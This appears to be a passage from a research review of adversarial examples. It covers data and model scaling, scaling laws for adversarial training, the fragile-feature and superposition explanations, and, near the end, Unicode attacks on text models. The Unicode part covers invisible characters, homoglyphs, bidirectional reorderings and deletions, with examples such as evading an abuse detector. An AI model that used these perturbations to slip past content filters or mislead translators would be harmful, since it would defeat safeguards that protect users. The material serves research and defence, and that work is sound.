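*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers altered test images in six ways, including random noise, coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate fell by an average of about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. On the fitted line, the rate is about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest.

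Even this modest effect may be overstated, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59), and a tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of 13.4 points. The choice of images mattered too. The alterations had a 10.3% success rate against DINOv2-G, the most robust model, slightly lower than against models trained on about 155 times as much data, and the researchers credit its carefully selected training set. Most of the alterations were plainly visible and none used a model's gradient, so the study provides little evidence about imperceptible perturbations. Ordinary photographs would probably help less against those, because they include rain, blur and odd styles but almost no perturbations matched to a gradient.

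Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks further on images with geometric masks over them. The networks got better at handling masks of other shapes, but not masks in other colours. As with the digit model and its grey backgrounds, training on one kind of change protected against some variations of it but not others.

### Scaling up adversarial training

The better test of the coverage argument adds natural images and perturbed copies together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10 in 238 training runs. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators, which are programs that learn to imitate a collection of images and can then produce any number of new ones. They generated seven sets of images of different quality and trained eight networks, with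 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. They showed each network almost every image only once, with a perturbation of up to 8/255 made against that network.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount of data:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, while $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. The fitted formula accurately predicted the losses for two sets of generated images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

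The results partly support the coverage argument. Adding training images helped, and improving their quality helped more. The previous record-holder had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size trained on more images scored about a point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used 500 million generated images, some of them repeats, to train a network that correctly classified 73.71% of test images under attack, a new record. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

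A generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce images that fall between those in the dataset, but it probably adds few kinds of image that the dataset lacks. The gains from generated images therefore suggest that 50,000 images were too few even for the kinds the dataset contains, as Schmidt and colleagues had suspected.

The formula also predicts that even with unlimited images as good as the originals, $E$ would stay above zero and robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which the researchers also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The record network needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates the formula across almost nine orders of magnitude. It could easily be wrong by a large factor, and it assumes today's training methods and network designs. Even if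 it were a thousand times too high, scaling alone would still be very expensive for a dataset of thumbnail pictures in ten categories.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which the record network failed under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and said whether they were confident. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, often because the attack had made a different animal or object appear. The others were too unclear to identify.

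| | All 10,000 attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The figures for people assume that people would have correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. This rounds up somewhat, since 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. The 10% is people's average error, and part of it is unrelated to the attack. On the 2,629 images, people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also mislabelled at least one in ten of the originals.

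Tramèr and colleagues had shown that changes within a large budget can turn one digit into another. Here the same thing happened at 8/255, a budget that most researchers treat as safe, even though nobody designed the attack to fool people. The network's robustness probably contributed. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more than attacks on ordinary ones did, presumably because faint patterns no longer fool a robust network and the attack has to change features that people also use.

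The formula's ceiling and people's accuracy are both about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. The agreement may be partly luck. The attack targeted one network, and attacking a different one would have produced different invalid images and a different figure for human accuracy. The raters were also few and came from the research team. Invalid images are a good reason to expect some ceiling, but they explain only a small part of the present shortfall, because 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors were on images that still fitted their labels.

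Other evidence suggests that robust networks make many mistakes that people do not share. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to split it from another. The design nearly guarantees this result, because whichever label a person picks matches only one of the two classifiers.

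A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap makes it less likely that the remaining errors of robust models are mostly ones people would make too, although the pictures don't directly test the 90% ceiling because they aren't small perturbations of photographs.

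### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took his models, scores each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. As of July 2026, according to Bunzel, the leaderboard's highest robust accuracy was 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255. Both scores dated from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer entries.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported a higher ImageNet figure of 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Their network had a billion parameters, and they adversarially trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then finished briefly with full-size images and stronger attacks. Some of their smaller runs help separate the effect of new images from that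 of longer training. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and ViT-H is a larger network than ViT-L.

| Network | Different images in the training set | Images shown in the main stage, with repeats | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 55.0% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | about 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
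| ViT-L | about 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | about 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

With everything else fixed, training on ten times as many different images added only 1.1 points. Showing the network about three times as many perturbed images from the same set added another 2.2. More images and longer training probably work together, since Wang and colleagues found that longer training on only the 1.3 million original images brought diminishing gains. They saw no sign of levelling off even in the largest run.

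The CIFAR-10 scores are consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast of slow growth, but they are a weak test of it. The leaderboard may lack new entries only because researchers have moved on to other problems, and 75% is too far below 90% to show whether robust accuracy would level off there. The forecast covered only CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet results don't test it, but they show that robust accuracy on larger photographs could still rise with scale in 2024, using about 15 times the compute of the previous best model.

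Both leaderboard records came from a change that required no new data. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) started from networks that other researchers had already adversarially trained, including Bartoldson and colleagues' record-holder. Each network contains channels, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places. They measured each channel's average activation over the training images and made the network replace any activation close to that average with the average, so that small variations no longer reached the next layer. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Even after adversarial training on hundreds of millions of images, the CIFAR-10 network had been responding to small variations that it barely needed and that an attacker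 could use.

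## Explanations based on the features a model learns

A classifier may respond to faint patterns because they help it identify what is in a photograph. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples are a direct result of this. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, so an invisible texture is as useful as the shape of an ear if both predict "cat" equally well. An attacker can then mislead the classifier by changing the texture without changing the ear.

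### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

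$$\text{useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but an adversarial perturbation can stop it from doing so. The simplest example is a pixel whose value shifts toward the correct label by less than $\varepsilon$ on average.

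Such features can exist because a classifier and a person measure closeness differently. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this difference for two classes of normally distributed data. The best classifier measures a change relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction. A tiny change in pixel values therefore counts as large where the data hardly vary, and this is correct if the classifier is given only natural data.

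### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and added a small perturbation that made the classifier choose it.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture that people would call a frog might now have the label "horse".
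4. They trained a new network from scratch on only these relabelled images.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing about real horses. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
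| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In CIFAR-10's order, "frog" comes after "dog" and "horse" comes after "frog", so the new network was trained on dogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled "horse". In an ordinary picture of a frog, the visible features therefore pointed to "horse", and only the fragile ones pointed to "frog". The network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

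Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. They meant this to keep only the features that a robust network uses. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was partly robust, although the dataset contained no extra photographs and no images perturbed to fool that network.

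The gain in robustness was limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the new network's robust accuracy at 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues say that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) treats this gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. They think instead that the new network rebuilt fragile features from the robust ones, since most successful attacks on it at 8/255 also affected other networks trained the same way. Nobody has yet filtered a dataset well enough to replace adversarial training.

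### How much the experiment proves

The perturbations may also have contained some visible evidence. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the version with random target classes. This leakage explains the fixed-order version less well, because the original content of each image is a much stronger visible cue and would lead the model to the wrong answer at test time.

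Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's attack fools one network while keeping the predictions of ten others, trained from different random starting points, at the original label. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The last two columns describe a network trained on the resulting images in the fixed-order version of the experiment.

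| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network gives the correct label | Retrained network gives the next label in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Attack built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the second attack, the retrained network learned only the visible content and its shifted labels. The first row also weakens the original result a little, because even with ordinary PGD, the retrained network followed the visible features more often than the fragile ones. The size of the effect depends on the attack, however. When Nakkiran used an ℓ2 budget instead, the network followed the fragile features slightly more often (33.2% versus 27.3%).

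Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Every image was entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large perturbations on this dataset. A ResNet18 was also robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction. It became fragile because its decision boundary bent around the mislabelled images.

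Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial examples could have other causes. They replied to Nakkiran that fixing such bugs would not solve the problem as long as useful fragile features also exist. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how many attacks come from bugs and how many from these features.

Crawford and colleagues estimated this for CIFAR-10. They took successful attacks on one network and measured how much the same images changed the average output of four other networks, identical except for their random starting points. If this average changed less than a tenth as much as it does between real images of the two classes, they counted the attack as exploiting a bug in the first network.

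| Budget | Bugs among attacks on an ordinary network | Bugs among attacks on an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Almost every attack on the ordinary network at the usual budget of 8/255 uses something that the five networks share. This measure relies on the assumption that whatever they share is a feature of the data, although networks of one design could also share a fault. Two checks support the assumption. A new network trained on images from attacks built not to transfer learned nothing from them, reaching an accuracy of only 7.8% to 11.3%. Small random crops, flips and rotations restored the original label for about 86% of those images, but for only 4.5% of images from ordinary attacks.

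The two weaknesses also respond differently to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the network's parameters instead of its input. The method cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to manipulate the fragile features. Crawford and colleagues call the bugs "blind spots" of a particular model, but they are not training blind spots, because all five networks had the same training data.

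### Three features in two dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the features a network uses. Another explanation is based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

Suppose that a layer has two units and must record three features, with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. It can give each feature a direction on the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

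$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The layer stores the point $h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3$. The next layer reads the first feature by multiplying $h$ by $v_1$, and because the directions overlap, it also picks up some of the other two:

$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3.$$

This causes no errors when features occur one at a time. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a unit that sets negative numbers to zero recovers 1, 0 and 0. A network can therefore store many features in little space if most of them are absent from most inputs.

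An attacker can change the network's output by changing several features at once. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when its reading of the first feature is above 0.5, and an image contains only that feature, with strength $a_1 = 0.7$. If the attacker can change each strength by up to 0.15, they can lower $a_1$ to 0.55 and raise the other two from 0 to 0.15. The correct output is still "yes", because $a_1$ is still above 0.5. But the other two features each lower the reading by 0.075, so it falls to 0.55 − 0.075 − 0.075 = 0.40 and the network outputs "no". With three units, the features could lie at right angles, so the reading would be 0.55 and the output would be correct.

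In a larger network, an attacker can use more overlapping features to change the reading of any one feature. If 1,000 other features each overlap with it by 0.03, changing each of them by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the reading by 0.3. Changing them in random directions would typically move it by about 0.01. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlaps between features in place of pixel weights.

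### Tests in toy models and real networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. They used a toy model from Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network compresses 100 artificial features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, in which each feature appeared in anywhere from a tenth to all of the inputs, and attacked each network with changes 10% as large as a typical input.

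Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks computed directly from the features' directions. Adversarial training produced networks that stored fewer features at a given rarity. In one pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

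In real networks, they could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition there. They compared ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. Since they could not measure superposition directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. The approximation should be less accurate when features overlap more. It was more accurate for more robust classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers have less superposition.

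PGD images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than unaltered images did. In the classifier's last stage, the average was 126 features for unaltered images, 128 for single-step FGSM images and 351 for PGD images. Attacks that add up interference should activate more features, but so might any image unlike the autoencoder's training images.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first released in October 2025, predicted the perturbations themselves. Their toy networks receive evidence for several classes, pass it through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and pick the class with the most evidence. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the best perturbation of a given length follows

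$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found were close to this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

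They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. An attack that turns "truck" into "car" may also lower the score for "horse" and raise it for "ship". Overlaps in the final layer should predict these side effects. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual score changes on CIFAR-10, excluding the two classes the attack aims to change.

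| Dimensions for 10 classes | Correlation | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, produced the same effect in networks without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

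These correlations measure the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. The networks with ten dimensions were still vulnerable, although overlaps between their classes predicted little about the perturbations. The attack may have used interference in earlier layers, which Stevinson and colleagues did not study in this experiment, or a different weakness. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The evidence that superposition causes a large share of the vulnerability in real classifiers is still indirect.

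### Whether adversarial training drops fragile features

Elimadi (August 2026) tries to connect the two explanations in a third toy study, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* The paper proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's network of 100 features and 20 units, and decided in advance which features would be fragile. The seventy fragile features had values of up to 0.2, and the other thirty had values of up to 6.0. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the seventy fragile features at all four levels of rarity. At two of those levels, the ordinarily trained networks dropped none.

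The result is clean partly because of Elimadi's setup. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1. That is about five times the largest value a fragile feature could have, so an attacker could completely overwrite any fragile feature, and the network lost very little by giving these features up. The network also reconstructed its input instead of classifying it, so the fragile features were faint but did not predict a label, whereas non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them do.

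An earlier experiment in the same paper showed that adversarial training can reduce superposition even when all the features have the same range of values. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary networks did, and they tended to drop those with more harmful overlaps.

Elimadi's account also allows another reading of the ResNet18 evidence. If robust networks have less superposition because they have given up fragile features, the reduction could be a side effect of robustness instead of its cause. Gorton and Lewis's finding about real networks would then be what Ilyas and colleagues' explanation predicts. Separating the two explanations would require changing superposition in a real classifier without changing its features.

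Researchers have so far connected the two explanations only in toy models. Stevinson and colleagues suggest a different connection, in which a feature's robustness depends on how the network stores it. The same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

### Are neurons already clean?

All of this assumes that networks pack unrelated features together. Much of the early evidence came from single neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata helped produce the evidence and now works at Goodfire, the company where Gorton and Lewis did their study.

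Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on its design and weak tools for inspecting it. With newer design features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

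Other researchers have found similar patterns by different methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a version of Qwen raised its loss by only 2.9%, though it still describes some neurons as genuinely having several meanings. Lewis, a coauthor of that paper, has contributed to both sides of this question.

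Critics doubt how far these results reach. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

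Finding clean neurons, which each represent a single feature, would weaken the case that superposition causes adversarial examples but not refute it. Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, and Gorton and Lewis treat this as evidence for their explanation because they think ordinary networks tangle features together. That evidence is weaker if good tools can interpret ordinary networks too.

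But features can overlap outside a model's neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in a language model's neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers through which the layers pass information. Stevinson and colleagues' argument about the final layer doesn't depend on neurons. ResNet-18 uses 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. At most 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the class directions must overlap.

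In the removal test, Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations hardly matter on ordinary text. They may matter more under attack, because an attacker can choose an input that makes many weak effects push the output in the same direction. The gains from MeanSparse suggest that they do. Attacking both Cammarata's cleaner version of InceptionV1 and the original would be a good test of whether messy neurons are a sign of harmful interference. If they are, the cleaner network should be harder to fool.

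### What each explanation predicts

Explanations based on fragile features, superposition and thin coverage lead to different expectations about attacks. The entries on the effect of more data are mostly inferences from how each mechanism works.

| | Fragile features | Superposition | Thin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Between models that learn the same patterns | Between models that arrange their features alike | Only where models happen to extrapolate alike |
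| Look of the perturbation | Meaningless to people, but informative about the target class | A mixture of many unrelated features | Nothing in particular |
| More ordinary training data | Little help, because the patterns keep predicting the label | Little help, because it adds no dimensions | Helps wherever it fills a gap |

Transfer is the hardest of these to explain by thin coverage. Two models with the same gap in their training might both make mistakes there, but the gap doesn't explain why they would choose the same wrong label, as Goodfellow and colleagues' models usually did. Fragile features would explain it, because the altered image contains real evidence for that label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the relabelled images. Nakkiran's images fitted the same trend, since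 they didn't transfer and models learned nothing from them.

Superposition predicts that attacks will transfer between networks only if the networks arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their toy networks by changing how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs varied independently, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred, and when a stronger pattern linked all the inputs, 98% did. Real photographs seem to be closer to the last case. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points had similar patterns of overlap between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99.

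The noise-like look of perturbations barely helps in choosing between the fragile-features and superposition explanations. The relabelling experiment shows that apparent noise can contain information about a class, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation requires. Gorton and Lewis reply that a perturbation made of many small, interfering pieces of useful features would teach a new network the same thing. Both explanations also fit the finding that attacks on robust networks sometimes make a different animal appear. Under the first, a robust network has fewer faint features for the attacker to use, and under the second, it has fewer overlaps between features.

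Training on perturbed copies of photographs improves robustness much more than adding ordinary photographs does. This supports fragile features and superposition as explanations more than a general shortage of photographs. Perturbed copies break the link between fragile patterns and labels, and training on them also penalises feature overlaps that an attacker could combine. More data can still help once training favours robust features, because a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that estimating them may take many examples.

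The explanations are compatible in that the data may contain useful but fragile patterns, a network may store them with overlaps, and ordinary training includes almost no perturbed images that would penalise either weakness. This lack of perturbed copies, a narrow form of thin coverage, allows both weaknesses to persist. Mislabelled examples and accidents of a single training run can add bugs of the kind found by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues.

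The fragile-features and superposition explanations lead to different predictions for a classifier with enough dimensions to store every feature at right angles. If fragility comes from the data, this classifier would still be easy to fool, because an attacker could reverse the faint patterns directly. It should be much harder to fool if fragility comes from interference between features. Stevinson and colleagues' uncompressed toy networks resisted every attack, but the artificial inputs contained no faint patterns that an attacker could reverse without changing the correct answer, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

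## Text that looks the same to a reader and different to a model

Fragile features and superposition explain how thousands of tiny changes to an image can add up to an error, but text can change only by whole characters or words. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, point out that readers and spell checkers notice an altered letter much more easily than an altered pixel, and that a single letter can change the meaning, as when "I hate you" loses its "h" and becomes "I ate you".

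A white-box attacker can still compute a gradient, because a language model turns each token into a vector. But a small step away from the vector for "dog" usually doesn't land on another token's vector, so the attacker has to replace the token. The nearest replacement may well be "cat", which a reader would notice.

An attacker can change a text's character codes without changing how it looks. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studied four ways of doing this.

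### From character codes to the screen and the model

Unicode gives each character a number, called a code point, and an encoding, nearly always UTF-8, stores each code point as one to four bytes. For example, "A" takes one byte, "£" two and "€" three (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*). To display text, software turns the bytes back into code points, applies any control characters, such as an instruction to write from right to left, and draws each remaining character as a glyph, the shape that the font supplies for it.

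Homoglyphs such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, but UTF-8 stores the first as one byte and the second as two.

The model's input starts from the same code points as the text on the screen, but no software draws it. Instead, the tokenizer matches stretches of the text against its vocabulary, and a word with one Cyrillic letter in it no longer matches the entry for the ordinary word.

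The result depends on the tokenizer. Older systems had a fixed list of words and either dropped any word not on it or replaced it with an "unknown" token. Pajola and Conti explain that replacement could turn "Liam meets Noel" into "unknown meets unknown". Tokenizers that use parts of words can often keep some of an unfamiliar word by splitting it into shorter pieces. Those that start from bytes can encode any character, but they produce a longer and less usual list of tokens. An invisible character inside a word has a similar effect, because byte-pair encoding merges only adjacent symbols and the invisible character separates the letters on either side.

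In 2021, Google Translate correctly rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal". When Boucher and colleagues typed the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, it returned "папа", the Russian for "father".

### Four ways to change the codes but not the picture

| Class | What the reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Nothing extra | An extra token, often "unknown", and a broken word if the character falls inside one |
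| Homoglyphs | A letter of the same or nearly the same shape | Rare or unknown tokens in place of a familiar word |
| Reorderings | The text in its normal order | The characters in their stored order, with control characters among them |
| Deletions | Nothing extra | A stray character and the backspace that removes it from view |

Reorderings exploit the Unicode control characters that let a writer set the display order of text by hand. Unicode needs these characters because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so an Arabic newspaper that quotes an English phrase mixes two directions. In one of Boucher and colleagues' examples, the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but the file stores the digits as 4321, after a control character that reverses them on screen. The translation program returned a French sentence with the account number 4321.

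Deletions are the least practical of the four. Most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker has to send the deletion codes directly. Later tests in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) found that deletions also left visible traces in most web browsers. Invisible characters and homoglyphs are easier to send, and *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both survive delivery as text messages.

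The number of changes to a text is a poor measure of how visible they are. An image gets visibly noisier as an attacker changes it more, but a hundred invisible characters are as hard to see as one. Boucher therefore says that an attacker can make more changes to a text with effectively no increase in visibility. This is true of characters that leave no mark, but less so of homoglyphs, many of which differ slightly in shape from the letters they replace.

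### Results on the systems of 2021

Boucher and colleagues attacked five open-source models and three commercial services. The systems' tasks were translating text, detecting abusive comments, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, picking out names, and recognising emotions. The researchers used only the systems' outputs. For each sentence, a search program started with random placements of up to five changes, recombined them, and kept the placements that did the most damage.

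Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four classes. Boucher and colleagues conclude that one change could seriously reduce a vulnerable model's performance and three could make most models useless. Their example for translation into French starts from the sentence "And I think about my father." BLEU measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation, and 100 is a perfect match.

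| Invisible characters added | BLEU | The French output, roughly in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it is the end of the line for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my fatty mass worries him. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" dozens of times, then fragments |

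In the first two errors, the model seems to have translated the pieces of words that the inserted characters had split. One character split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end", and another split "father" into "fat" and "her".

An abuse detector from IBM gave "You are a coward and a fool" a toxicity score of 96.8%. Inserting five stray letters, each followed by a backspace, lowered the score to 8.2%. Across 250 abusive sentences, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions each sharply reduced the detector's performance, by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect.

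The researchers also tried to obtain particular wrong answers. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts on the sentence-pair task, 79.2% on emotions and 90.2% on names. The first figure overstates the attack's success, because one of the three target labels was always the correct one, so about a third of attempts would have succeeded with no change. Excluding those attempts, the success rate was about 70%. For names, an attempt counted as a success if even one token in the sentence received the target label.

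Pajola and Conti tested a simpler attack in the same year. They inserted invisible characters into the negative words of hateful tweets, without any search, and affected 11 of 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 8 of them strongly. Under this attack, Google Translate turned a threat to kill someone into the Italian for "I love you".

These results all come from systems that are now at least five years old and that may have changed soon after both teams informed the companies. Popular language models now recognise and repair many homoglyphs, though not all, according to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026).

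### Whether rare codes are a training blind spot

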